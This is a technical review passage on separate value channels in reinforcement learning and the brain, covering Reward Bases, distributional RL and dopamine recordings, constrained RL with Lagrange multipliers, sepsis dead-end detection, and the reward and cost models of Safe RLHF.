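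Millidge and colleagues write that the agent can instantly compute the optimal values for any new set of needs, but their derivation supports a narrower claim, because each table predicts rewards under the behaviour the animal was following when it learned. Suppose the thicket also has a careful path, with 6 units of food and a harm of 1. Before the injury this path is worth 5, less than the thorny path, so the animal takes the thorny path and the values at the entrance describe that path. After the injury the careful path is worth 4, more than the meadow, but the entrance still scores 2, so the animal goes to the meadow. The new weights correct the choice between the two places only on the assumption that the animal would behave as before inside each one. Mahajan and Seymour showed that values learned on-policy can also deteriorate while the animal pursues something else.

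In the main simulation, an agent searched a 6 × 6 room for whichever of three objects was currently valuable. Each time the valuable object changed, the Reward Bases agent recovered much faster than a single-value learner, though it still needed some retraining. Millidge and colleagues attribute the retraining to inaccurate estimates after limited experience, but stored values that reflect outdated behaviour could also contribute. The Reward Bases agent did about as well as one using the successor representation, which stores how often each state leads to every other state, but stored 108 numbers for this room instead of 1,296.

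The salt experiment also shows that splitting rewards by sign would not have been enough. The salty water was a punishment to the rats, so a sign split would have stored it in the loss channel. Lowering the weight on losses to zero could make the rats indifferent to the salt lever, but no positive weight could make the lever attractive. Reward Bases stores the amount of salt and weights it by the rats' need, which can change from negative to positive. Millidge and colleagues have to assume that rats can sense the amount of salt and have a built-in table for it.

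An animal's needs may also affect what it learns. Fish that encountered a stimulus while hungry later chose it much more often than an equally palatable one they had encountered while full. A version of the model accounts for this by multiplying each prediction error by the current need. In this version, the animal learns slowly about anything it does not currently need, so it knows less about those things if it needs them later.

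### Several learners for several needs

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, tested whether separate learners also help an agent learn. Their simulated agent moved around a grid with four resources and had an internal level of each, like blood sugar or hydration. The levels fell steadily, and the agent had to keep all four at 5. Each agent ran once, for 30,000 steps, with every level starting at 0.5.

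One agent was a single DQN, rewarded for reducing its overall distance from the four targets. The other consisted of four DQNs, each rewarded only for its own resource, and it took the action with the largest sum of Q-values across the four networks. The two agents had the same total number of adjustable parameters, and the researchers tuned the discount factor for the single DQN.

The single learner did better with longer periods of random exploration early in training, up to 10,000 steps. The agent with four learners matched or beat the best single learners with almost no random exploration. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that when one learner determines the action, the others end up in places they would not have visited. They scored agents by their average distance from the targets, which does not measure how long an agent would survive.

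Halfway through another test, the researchers fixed one internal level at 20, a value the agents had never encountered. The single learner then struggled to control the other three levels and did not clearly recover, while the four-learner agent was hardly affected. The reward formulas may explain part of this. Each separate learner is rewarded for reducing the squared gap between its level and the target, so closing a gap from 2 to 1 earns 4 - 1 = 3. The single learner is rewarded for reducing the square root of the summed fourth powers of all four gaps. With one gap stuck at 15 and the other two levels on target, the same improvement earns only about 0.03. The fixed level therefore almost erased the single learner's reward for controlling the other levels. A single learner rewarded for reducing the plain sum of the four squared gaps would not have had this problem.

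Each of the four learners updated its estimates as if its own best next action would be taken, which can make the sum of their estimates misleading. A discount factor of 0.5 probably limited the damage, because a reward five steps away counts for about 3% of its value. *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023) reports the same advantages in a wider range of environments, and that agents made of several learners coped better as the number of needs grew. The learners divide the task by need, and each can receive both positive and negative rewards, so the results don't show that a gain channel and a loss channel would have the same benefits.

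### Dopamine neurons that respond differently

If the brain uses Reward Bases, dopamine neurons should differ in the type of reward they respond to. Millidge and colleagues reanalysed recordings of 19 dopamine neurons from one monkey, which saw pictures that predicted different amounts of juice or banana. All 19 neurons responded to how much the monkey valued the reward, and in 7 the response also depended on the reward's type. One neuron fired less than usual when a picture predicted the largest portion of banana, the monkey's second-favourite reward. Most neurons responded to both juice and banana, so the data do not support a strict division between juice neurons and banana neurons. The preprint counted 13 type-selective neurons using a different analysis, so the number depends on the method.

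Dopamine neurons could also differ because they receive different information about the situation. The neuroscience news site The Transmitter reports that when Ben Engelhard brought Nathaniel Daw puzzling recordings from mice performing a complex decision task, Daw first advised him to fit them to the standard theory of a single prediction error. Daw's group later developed an account called the feature-specific prediction error. Suppose the value of a mouse's situation is the sum of contributions from its position and a visual cue. When the cue appears and adds 2 to the value, the neurons that track the cue's contribution respond, but those that track position do not. When the reward arrives, all of them respond in much the same way.

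In this account, the brain divides the inputs to the prediction, but every part predicts the same overall reward. It explains varied responses without separate value estimates for food, water or harm, so the animal has none to reweight. *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* reports visual responses consistent with this account in dopamine neurons that project to the dorsomedial striatum, but notes that these responses could come from another visual area. Millidge and colleagues checked whether their monkey's neurons were just responding more strongly to particular pictures, and found that value and reward type described the responses more simply.

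Changing an animal's needs is a better way to separate the two accounts. In an experiment that Millidge and colleagues simulated, rats ate their fill of one of two rewards. On the next trial, before they had received that reward again, the lever for it triggered a smaller release of dopamine. A single stored value cannot explain this. A set of value tables could, but the animal might instead learn which reward each lever brings and judge the lever by how much it wants that reward now. Dopamine neurons could provide the signal for this learning, since *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors* cites evidence from rats and people that these neurons also respond when a different reward of equal value replaces the expected one.

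## Risk sensitivity and the rival account from distributional learning

Dopamine neurons may differ in how strongly they respond to good and bad surprises, which would let the brain learn about risk from a single stream of net rewards, without separate channels for gains and losses. The idea comes from machine learning, and its simplest version needs only one value.

### One value, two learning rates

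An agent with a single value can learn to avoid gambles if it learns faster from disappointments than from pleasant surprises:

V ← V + α₊ δ, if the prediction error δ is positive

V ← V + α₋ δ, if δ is negative

Suppose a coin flip pays +10 or -10. The value stops drifting when the upward and downward steps balance on average:

½ α₊ (10 - V) = ½ α₋ (V + 10)

Let t be the positive rate's share of the two rates, α₊/(α₊ + α₋). The balance then becomes t(10 - V) = (1 - t)(V + 10), which gives

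V = 20t - 10

With equal learning rates, t is 0.5 and the value is 0, the true average. With t = 0.2 the value is -6, and with t = 0.8 it is +6. At -6, a win produces an error of +16 and a loss an error of -4, so the updates cancel on average only if the agent learns four times as fast from losses. Because this agent values the flip at -6, it would rather lose 5 for certain than take it.

The same agent values a flip between 0 and 10 at 10t = 2, although neither outcome is a loss. It values a sure 5 at 5, because an outcome that never varies stops producing errors. So the agent is averse to variation in general, and the strength of that aversion doesn't depend on where zero is.

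Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, developed risk-sensitive versions of several well-known algorithms and showed that they converge under the usual conditions. An agent using these algorithms avoids randomness in outcomes but is not deterred by harm it can avoid. In the corridor with the staircase, where every move works as intended, it learns the correct value of 7.29 for walking to the charger, whereas a MaxPain agent with equal weights does not walk there.

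Unequal rates also distort probabilities. If an option pays 10 with probability p and otherwise nothing, its value settles at 10 × tp/[tp + (1 - t)(1 - p)]. With t = 0.2, a 90% chance counts as 69% and a 10% chance as 3%. A later paper with the same title, *Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning*, generalises this by passing the prediction error through a utility function, a curve that sets how much each size of error matters. With suitable curves, the agents reproduce features of prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose under risk, including different attitudes to risk for gains and losses. Two fixed rates cannot produce this difference. With t = 0.2, the agent values a coin flip between 0 and -10 at -8, so it prefers a sure loss of 5, whereas people often gamble to avoid a sure loss.

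In *Neural Prediction Errors Reveal a Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement-Learning Process in the Human Brain*, Niv, Edlund and colleagues (2012) studied people who learned payoffs from experience. One option always paid 20 cents, and another paid 40 cents half the time and otherwise nothing. Activity in the nucleus accumbens closely followed a prediction error, and the values the researchers extracted from it reflected risk as well as the average payoff. In the model with two learning rates, the learned value of the gamble settles at 40t cents, where t is the rate for positive errors divided by the sum of both rates, so a person with t = 0.3 would value it at 12 cents.

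### Many learners, one distribution

A learner with t = 0.2 does not learn the average reward, and it gives a coin flip between +10 and -10 the same value as a sure loss of 6. Distributional reinforcement learning solves both problems by training many learners on the same rewards, each with its own t. The table shows the values that five of them settle on for three options that all average 0.

| t | Sure 0 | +10 or -10, half the time each | +10 or -10, a quarter of the time each, otherwise 0 |
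|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | -8 | -6.7 |
| 0.3 | 0 | -4 | -2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 8 | 6.7 |

The learner with t = 0.5 settles on the average, and the values of the others reflect the spread and shape of the outcomes around it. Statisticians call these values expectiles. If each learner instead moves by a fixed step up or down, whatever the size of the error, it settles on a quantile, the level below which a fraction t of the outcomes fall. For the flip between +10 and -10, every learner with t below 0.5 then settles at -10, and every learner with t above 0.5 settles at +10.

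Researchers call learners with high t optimistic and those with low t pessimistic. An optimistic learner predicts a good outcome that can happen, whereas a sum of two best-case values may be unattainable.

In tasks with several steps, a learner that uses only its own prediction for the next state counts the risk of each step separately. Suppose an agent faces two successive flips between +10 and -10, without discounting. The learner with t = 0.2 values the second flip at -6, so before the first flip it expects a total of either 4 or -16, and it settles at -12. A learner with the same t that trained on the totals would settle at -8.6, because a win and a loss cancel half the time. Distributional agents therefore build each learner's target from a prediction drawn at random from all the learners' predictions for the next state. With many quantile learners, these draws follow the real distribution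 of outcomes, and the set of learners learns the distribution of the totals. With expectile learners, the draws match the real distribution only approximately.

Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, report that learning distributions can at least double the performance of deep learning agents. As an example, they tested a version of DQN with 200 predictors on 57 Atari games. Part of the improvement comes from better internal representations. After training on Ms. Pac-Man, the screen's contents could be reconstructed much more accurately from this network's last layer than from an ordinary DQN's. An agent doesn't need to be cautious to benefit, since it can learn the whole distribution and still choose actions by its average.

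### Dopamine neurons with different reversal points

Dabney and colleagues asked whether dopamine neurons carry the errors of many learners with different values of t. They reanalysed recordings that Neir Eshel, Naoshige Uchida and others had made from mice. In one task, six mice received drops of water that varied at random among seven sizes, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. A neuron's reversal point is the drop size at which its response switches from a pause to a burst. Under the standard theory, all neurons compare the reward with the same average and so share one reversal point.

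Across the 40 recorded neurons, the lowest reversal point fell between the two smallest drops and the highest between the two largest. A 5-microlitre drop made 13 neurons fire significantly above their baseline and 10 significantly below it. Dabney and colleagues estimated each reversal point twice, from separate halves of the trials, and the two estimates had a correlation of 0.58, which measurement noise alone would not produce. The mouse with the most recorded cells showed the same pattern, with 6 of its 16 neurons firing above baseline for the 5-microlitre drop and 5 below.

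In a task with five other mice, odours signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of water. A learner with t = 0.8 values these odours at 0.31, 0.80 and 0.97 of a full reward, so it treats the 50% odour almost like the 90% one. With t = 0.2 the values are 0.03, 0.20 and 0.69, so the 50% odour is closer to the 10% one. Of 31 dopamine neurons, 10 were significantly optimistic in this sense and 9 were significantly pessimistic, compared with about 3 in total expected by chance. Neurons that release the inhibitory chemical GABA, which probably supply the predictions to dopamine neurons, varied in the same way.

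The theory also links a neuron's reversal point to the shape of its response. If a neuron gains 3 spikes per second for each unit of reward above its reversal point and loses 1 for each unit below it, its share of positive slope is 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75, and the theory predicts a high reversal point. In the recordings, neurons with larger shares did tend to have higher reversal points. The average share was 0.48, so pauses grew about as steeply as bursts over this range of rewards. That is steeper than Daw and colleagues expected for neurons with such low baseline rates.

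Dabney and colleagues treated the 40 reversal points and slopes as a set of expectiles and searched for the reward distribution that fitted them best. The best fit reproduced several of the peaks in the distribution the mice had experienced, but the same procedure did not do so for a simulated standard learner.

The recordings are open to other readings. In 2016, Eshel and colleagues concluded from the same drop-size experiment that dopamine neurons share a common response function. Dabney and colleagues examined a window from 200 to 600 milliseconds after the reward, which leaves out an initial burst that occurs for every drop size. They also pooled neurons from different mice and mostly from different sessions, and a mouse may expect more on some days than on others. To check for this, they measured how much the mice licked before the reward, and found no link between licking and a neuron's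 optimism.

They also simulated other explanations. In one simulation, every neuron holds the same prediction but adds its own constant to the error. Reversal points then differ reliably between neurons, but those with relatively steep bursts have lower reversal points, whereas in the recordings they have higher ones. A curved response can create a false link between slope and reversal point, but the link in the recordings remained when they fitted curved functions instead of straight lines.

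The later paper *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* derives the asymmetry from normalisation, in which the brain scales its response to a reward by a term that includes the reward itself. If dopamine neurons differ in the settings of this process, they produce unequal slopes without different learning rates. That would give the distributional account a mechanism, but it also means that unequal slopes could arise for reasons unrelated to risk. Others have offered different explanations of the 2020 data, and some doubt that the brain holds a probabilistic code for value at all. In support of the distributional account, Muller, Butler and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex*, found signs of distributional learning in monkeys' prefrontal neurons, including unequal learning rates.

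Most of these analyses used amounts or chances of water. Dabney and colleagues also examined responses to unexpected water and unexpected puffs of air. Neurons differed consistently in how they responded to water relative to air puffs, as in simulations of distributional learning. The recordings show that neurons encode different values for the same gain, which a single gain value cannot explain. But the water and the puffs came separately, so the recordings do not show how the brain combines a gain with a simultaneous harm.

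### Spread in the striatum

If dopamine neurons teach many predictions, the striatum should store them. Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, trained thirsty mice on six odours. Two odours predicted no water, two predicted 4 microlitres, and two predicted 2 or 6 microlitres with equal probability. The fixed and variable rewards have the same average, so a learner that tracks only averages should store the same value for both. Using two odours for each distribution let the researchers separate the effect of the distribution from the effect of the odour. The mice licked equally in anticipation of the fixed and variable rewards.

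In the preprint version, Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2024) recorded 13,997 neurons in the striatum of 12 mice. In the second before the reward, the main pattern of activity separated odours that predicted water from those that did not. The next pattern separated odours that predicted fixed rewards from those that predicted variable ones. Two odours with the same reward distribution produced more similar activity than two with the same average reward but different spreads. A classifier trained to tell one fixed-reward odour from one variable-reward odour also did better than chance on the other pair, so the striatum represents spread in a way that generalises across odours. The effect was strongest in the lateral shell of the nucleus accumbens.

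The population as a whole encodes the spread of rewards. Lowet and colleagues found fewer single neurons that tracked spread than preferences for particular odours alone would produce. The activity pattern that distinguished odours predicting fixed rewards from those predicting variable rewards accounted for only about 10% of the variation in activity between odours, compared with 73% for the main pattern.

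In their model, the two striatal pathways represent different parts of the reward distribution. D1 neurons learn more from positive errors and become optimistic, while D2 neurons learn more from negative errors and become pessimistic. D2 neurons also fire less when they predict more reward. For the variable odour, a learner settles at 4t + 2 microlitres, so a D1 learner with t = 0.8 settles at 5.2 and a D2 learner with t = 0.2 settles at 2.8. Both settle at 4 for the fixed odour and 0 for no water. D1 responses to the variable odour should therefore differ more from responses to the no-water odour than responses to the fixed odour do. D2 responses to the variable odour should differ less. The researchers imaged 945 D1 neurons and 1,106 D2 neurons in separate groups of mice and found both patterns.

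Before training, they also destroyed many of the dopamine neurons that project to the lateral accumbens on one side of the brain in five mice. The striatum on that side still separated water from no water, but it separated fixed from variable odours less well. This suggests that dopamine matters more for learning the spread than the average, though surviving dopamine neurons or signals from the intact side could have preserved the average.

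In other mice, light excited or inhibited D1 or D2 neurons after the odour ended and before the water came. The effects on licking matched the two pathways' usual roles. The model also reproduced how the size of the effect varied between odours, and it fitted better than models with most other codes. An almost identical model that used quantiles fitted about as well.

The study does not show that mice use the stored spread. They never had to choose between the fixed and the variable odour, and their licking did not differ between the two. Treating D1 and D2 neurons as opposites also raises an older problem. According to *Dynamics of striatal action selection and reinforcement learning*, they have opposing effects on action but highly correlated activity, which is hard to reconcile with many learning models. Lowet and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that both groups become active when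 an animal's rewards become more uncertain, because greater uncertainty adds weight to both ends of the distribution.

If separate cells represent different parts of a distribution, the cells for one end could also be lost. *Depression as a disorder of distributional coding* (2025) simulates the loss of optimistic predictors and finds that it produces low mood, weaker responses to reward and risk aversion. With the five learners above, the average prediction for a flip between 0 and 10 is 5. Without the learners at t = 0.7 and 0.9, it is 3, while a sure 5 is still worth 5. The claim that depression selectively affects optimistic dopamine neurons is the most speculative part. Changes in how the neurons respond, with no loss of activity, could produce the same symptoms.

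### Three agents and three choices

The accounts differ on choices between options with equal net averages. In the table, the scalar agent learns only the average net reward. The two-channel agent learns Q+ and Q- and weights losses double when choosing. The distributional agent learns the distribution of the net reward and chooses by its prediction at t = 0.2. Each cell gives the values of the two options.

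| Choice | Scalar | Gain and loss channels | Distributional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip between +10 and -10, or a sure 0 | 0 or 0 | -5 or 0 | -6 or 0 |
| Flip between 0 and 10, or a sure 5 | 5 or 5 | 5 or 5 | 2 or 5 |
| Gain of 10 joined to a harm of 10, or nothing | 0 or 0 | -10 or 0 with a source split, 0 or 0 with a sign split | 0 or 0 |

The scalar agent is indifferent in every case. The two-channel agent avoids the flip between +10 and -10 because it has stored the average loss of 5. A sign split also captures this loss, since the gain and the loss never arrive together. The two-channel agent is indifferent between a sure 5 and a flip between 0 and 10, because its gain channel stores only an average. Adding 10 to every outcome of the first flip turns it into a flip between 0 and 20, and the two-channel agent no longer prefers the safe option.

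The two-channel agent's apparent risk sensitivity is therefore an aversion to losses, and it depends on where zero lies. The two channels also have the same values, Q+ = 5 and Q- = -5, for the coin flip between +10 and -10 as for a certain gain of 5 combined with a certain harm of 5.

The distributional agent represents the spread of outcomes regardless of where zero lies, and it can change its attitude to risk when it chooses by using a different learner. A single learner with t = 0.2 would make the same three choices, but it could not become less risk-averse without retraining. Neither agent can detect a harm that a gain has already cancelled out.

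### Whether the accounts compete

The two designs discard different information, and an agent can use both. An agent with one set of learners for gains and another for harms would distinguish the options in all three choices, but it would still not know which gain occurs with which harm. Suppose one option brings either a gain of 10 or a harm of 10, with equal chances, and another brings both together half the time and otherwise nothing. Gains have the same distribution in both options, and so do harms, but the net result of the second option is always 0. To tell the two options apart, the agent has to learn the joint distribution of gains and harms, as the algorithm in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* does.

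For the brain, some versions of the accounts do compete, because they differ in how many errors dopamine carries. *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns* sets out two models in which D1 and D2 neurons each store a value. In one, both values learn from a shared error:

δ = R + γ(V1' + V2') - (V1 + V2)

where V1 and V2 are the D1 and D2 values now and V1' and V2' those in the next state. In the other, each value has its own error. If D1 learns more from positive errors and D2 more from negative ones, a shared error keeps pushing the two values apart. If both also slowly decay, the gap between them comes to measure spread, as in *Learning Reward Uncertainty in the Basal Ganglia*.

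*Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration* uses the same scheme to explain how animals decide when to explore. OpAL's two weights also learn from a single error. If the brain worked this way, its dopamine neurons would share one reversal point. With separate errors they would have many different reversal points, as the 2020 recordings suggest.

Lowet and colleagues proposed that optimistic dopamine neurons form a loop with D1 neurons and pessimistic ones form a separate loop with D2 neurons. According to The Transmitter, an October 2025 preprint from Uchida's group describes midbrain dopamine neurons as calculating the prediction error from D1 input. If D1 input alone supplies the prediction, it is unclear how pessimistic dopamine neurons could form a loop with D2 neurons.

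The D2 neurons in Lowet's mice also do not behave like a loss channel. Many fired less after odours that predicted water than after odours that predicted nothing. A loss channel should respond equally to both, because it assigns both a value of 0.

Signals about harm may exist elsewhere in the dopamine system. *Broadly-projecting mesolimbic dopamine neurons implement a distributional critic across the striatum* (Matias et al., 2025), a conference abstract, describes recordings of dopamine fibres across the striatum. Reward prediction errors appeared everywhere, but unpleasant puffs of air activated fibres in the dorsomedial striatum and caused a brief two-phase response in the dorsolateral striatum. The neurons that carried only reward errors projected widely and varied as a quantile code requires. Matias et al. propose that a distributional learner for reward coexists with other signals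 about particular outcomes. The responses to puffs could still reflect surprise or alertness, so they do not yet establish a second value.

Recordings could settle more if the same animal experienced gains and harms together. Suppose an experimenter adjusts the amount of water until a mouse is indifferent between getting the water with a puff of air and getting nothing, so the water counts as +10 and the puff as -10. One odour then always predicts both together, a second predicts either water or a puff with equal probability, and a third predicts nothing. The table shows what each kind of learner would store.

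| Odour predicts | Gain channel | Loss channel | Optimistic learner, t = 0.8 | Pessimistic learner, t = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water and puff together | 10 | -10 | 0 | 0 |
| Water or puff, half the time each | 5 | -5 | 6 | -6 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neurons in a gain or a loss channel should respond most strongly to the odour that predicts both water and a puff. Neurons that encode a distribution of net value should respond to that odour as they do to the one that predicts nothing, and should differ from one another only for the odour whose outcome is uncertain. A brain with a distribution in each channel would show both kinds of response, and would also distinguish fixed from variable amounts of water, as the striatum did in Lowet's mice. The same experiment could look for the fast serotonin signal for punishment that Daw and colleagues proposed.

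Dabney and colleagues suggested two further tests. A neuron that is more optimistic than its neighbours in one task should remain so in others, whatever the rewards. Artificially activating optimistic neurons during learning should also shift the distribution an animal learns, and therefore its choices between safe and risky options. Other properties of the neurons could complicate these tests. According to Neuroscience News, a group including Sousa proposed that dopamine neurons differ in their sensitivity to when a reward will come as well as to its size, so a neuron tuned to early rewards could look pessimistic about a large but distant one.

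## Separate cost estimates with explicit limits

A designer who wants a two-channel robot to collide less often can put more weight on losses, but the weight does not tell her how many collisions to expect. In constrained reinforcement learning, she chooses that number first. She supplies a reward, a separate cost that measures harm, and a cost limit d. The agent then looks for the policy π that solves

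maximise J(π) while J_C(π) ≤ d

where J(π) is the policy's expected return and J_C(π) its expected total cost. Costs are positive numbers, so a cost estimate is a loss value with its sign flipped. The agent receives reward and cost as two signals, as under a source split.

### A price on harm

Most algorithms turn the limit into a price per unit of cost, called the Lagrange multiplier and written λ. As *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, the agent works in alternating steps on the quantity

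J(π) - λ [J_C(π) - d]

It first changes its policy to raise this quantity at the current price. Then it adjusts the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η [cost - d])

where η is a step size. The price rises when the measured cost exceeds the limit and falls when there is room to spare, but never drops below zero.

One critic estimates reward and another estimates cost. In *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), for example, the reward critic, the cost critic and the actor are three separate small neural networks. An action's score is its reward advantage minus λ times its cost advantage. Suppose an action brings 2 more reward and 1 more cost than the critics predicted. If λ is 1.5, the action scores 0.5 and the agent learns to take it more often, but if λ is 3, it scores -1 and the agent learns to take it less often.

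Both critics evaluate the agent's current policy, so their weighted sum is exact for any fixed weights. Keeping them separate is useful because the multiplier keeps changing and, as in Reward Bases, separate values can be reweighted without relearning. According to the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the critics usually learn fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest, so that the multiplier follows lasting trends.

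### Three policies and a limit of 2

Suppose an agent can follow one of three policies, and the limit on expected cost is 2. The table shows each policy's score (reward minus price times cost) at four prices.

| Policy | Reward | Cost | Price 1 | Price 4/3 | Price 2 | Price 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 4 | 6 | 4.67 | 2 | -10 |
| Y | 6 | 1 | 5 | 4.67 | 4 | 1 |
| Z | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

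X exceeds the limit, so the best single policy is Y, with a reward of 6. But the agent can earn more by choosing randomly between the two. If it follows X one third of the time and Y otherwise, its expected cost is (4 + 1 + 1)/3 = 2 and its expected reward is (10 + 6 + 6)/3 = 7.33.

No fixed price leads the agent to this mixture. The agent picks X below 4/3, Y between 4/3 and 4, and Z above 4. At exactly 4/3, X and Y tie, and so does every mixture of them, including always following X, which incurs twice the permitted cost. *ReLOAD* (2023) calls the belief that the right fixed price solves the problem the "scalarization fallacy". An ordinary task with a single reward always has a best policy that involves no randomness, but a constrained task may not. Extreme limits are an exception, since with a limit of 4 or more, for instance, the agent could always follow X.

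The multiplier rule produces the mixture only as an average over rounds. Suppose λ starts at 0 and the step size is 0.1. The agent follows X, which exceeds the limit by 2, so λ rises by 0.2 per round. After seven rounds λ is 1.4, and the agent switches to Y, which stays 1 below the limit and lowers λ to 1.3. The agent then returns to X and repeats the cycle X, Y, Y from there. It follows X exactly one third of the time, but the policy in any single round is either X or Y, so stopping training and keeping the current policy does not give the mixture.

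Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, proved a general version of this. Under standard conditions, the agent's behaviour over the whole run meets the limits and earns close to the best possible reward, but its policy at any one moment may be far from the best. To address this, they treat λ as part of the state. The agent learns how to act for every value of λ and keeps updating λ after training ends.

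Their example is a monitoring task in which an agent has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in a third region between them. Tossing a coin at every step solves it. If the designer instead assigns a fixed reward to each region, equal rewards make every behaviour equally good, and unequal rewards make some other behaviour better than the required one.

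### Harm while the price catches up

In the three-policy example, the agent incurred twice the permitted cost during the first seven rounds. Its average cost was 2.14 over the first 100 rounds and moved closer to 2 after that, but this didn't undo the early harm. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same weakness. For a fixed policy, the best multiplier is zero until the average cost exceeds the limit, so the penalty can lag behind the policy when cost estimates arrive late.

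Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found that the multiplier also oscillates and overshoots, which causes further violations during training. The ordinary rule for updating the multiplier adds up past excesses over the cost limit. Their rule, borrowed from engineering, also responds to the size of the current excess and to how quickly the cost is changing. They reported better performance on Safety Gym, a set of simulated safety tasks. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between this rule and the ordinary one, even after considerable tuning. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds a controller that estimates disturbances and treats both earlier rules as special cases, though its tests are also all in simulation.

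A limit that no policy can meet causes a different failure. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a simulated agent that was required never to touch the ground. The multiplier grew without bound, the critic's errors exploded and performance collapsed. Normalising the multipliers kept them bounded. Even when the agent could meet the limits, imposing them all at once made it obey them but fail completely at its main task. Adding success at the task as another requirement gave the best results.

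### Values for irreversible harm

A limit on average cost suits harms that an agent can make up for later. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) used two values to deal with a harm that an agent cannot make up for. They wanted to find treatments that intensive-care doctors should avoid, and defined a dead-end as a condition from which the patient will die whatever the doctors do next.

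One network learns from a reward of -1 when a patient dies and 0 otherwise, and another from +1 when a patient recovers and 0 otherwise. Both use best-case backups without discounting. The death value Q_D of a treatment therefore lies between -1 and 0, and its magnitude is the lowest probability of death that later care could achieve. A value of -1 for every treatment means the patient is in a dead end. MaxPain's worst-case backup would not work here, because it would give the probability of death under the most harmful later care, which may be high even for patients who are doing well.

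The death value, Q_D, also sets a safety limit: the probability of choosing a treatment should be at most 1 + Q_D. For example, doctors should choose a treatment with a death value of -0.8 no more than 20% of the time.

If every hospital stay ends in either death or recovery, the exact recovery value is always 1 + Q_D, so in theory the recovery network adds no information. Fatemi and colleagues make the same point about the case in which the death values are exact. They train both networks because each is trained on limited records and has its own errors, so a warning from both is more credible than a warning from one.

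They applied the method to the records of 19,611 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, of whom 1,881 died. Each step covered four hours, and the 25 possible treatments combined five levels of intravenous fluid with five levels of drugs that raise blood pressure. They raised a red flag at a death value of -0.25 or a recovery value of 0.75, both of which correspond to a 25% risk of death. They judged a patient's condition by the median value over the 25 treatments, because the highest value is often an estimation error for a treatment doctors rarely give.

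The test data covered 2,660 survivors and 282 non-survivors whose records were not used in training. A day before death, the method flagged more than 12% of the treatments given to non-survivors, with a false positive rate of 0.6%. Two days before death, it identified 2.7% of non-survivors as already in a dead-end, with a false positive rate of 0.2%. Red flags lasted more than eight hours for 32.6% of non-survivors and 0.5% of survivors. The estimated values started to fall four to eight hours before the first flag, and at that point the networks rated other treatments as safer than the ones given.

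Small error rates matter when most patients survive. If all the test patients had records reaching back two days, 2.7% of the non-survivors is about 8 people and 0.2% of the survivors is about 5. A median risk of 25% is also far from certain death, and Fatemi and colleagues warn against treating red flags as exact dead-ends or using them to deny treatment. They did not test the method on another hospital's data or ask clinicians to review its advice. The records cannot show whether a patient would have lived with different care. *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends the method by learning the whole distribution of returns and judging each treatment by its expected worst-case outcome, which makes the warnings more conservative.

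A robot critic from June 2026 divides its estimates in a related way. Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs*, trained a two-armed robot on tasks such as putting a marker in a soft pouch and zipping it up. Each attempt produced only one piece of feedback, success or failure. A viability head estimates the probability p that the robot will still succeed from its current state, and an efficiency head, trained only on successful attempts, estimates how many steps remain. Each head then measures how much an action improved its estimate (A_v and A_e), and the action's weight in training is

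g = 1 + tanh[(1 - p) A_v + p A_e]

where tanh squeezes any number into the range from -1 to 1. Take an action that improves viability by 1 but wastes time, with an efficiency advantage of -1. When p is 0.1 its weight is 1.66, and when p is 0.9 its weight is 0.34. The robot therefore learns to rescue shaky attempts first and to hurry only when success is likely. A fixed mixing weight could not do both.

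| Task | Success before online training | After equal online training | Best result with more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pencil pouch | 36% | 60% | 92% |
| Paper bag | 44% | 78% | 88% |
| Snack bag | 12% | 22% | 38% |

With equal training, the method had the highest success rate on all three tasks, and the viability head beat every rival method even without the efficiency head. Adding the efficiency head shortened successful attempts by 32 to 162 frames. Each figure comes from 50 trials, so the snack-bag gain from 12% to 22% is only five extra successes. The design has no cost limit, and the critic needs failures to learn viability.

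### Reward and cost models for language models

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and the language model learns to write replies that score well. A single score has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, and *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) notes that this may give helpfulness too much weight.

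*Safe RLHF* (2023) collected judgements of helpfulness and harmfulness separately. It trained a reward model on comparisons of helpfulness, and a cost model on comparisons of harmfulness and labels marking each reply as safe or unsafe. The cost model treats each label as a comparison with an imaginary reply on the border between safe and unsafe, which has a cost of zero. Unsafe replies therefore get positive costs and safe ones get negative costs. A cost of 2 corresponds to an 88% chance that the reply counts as unsafe.

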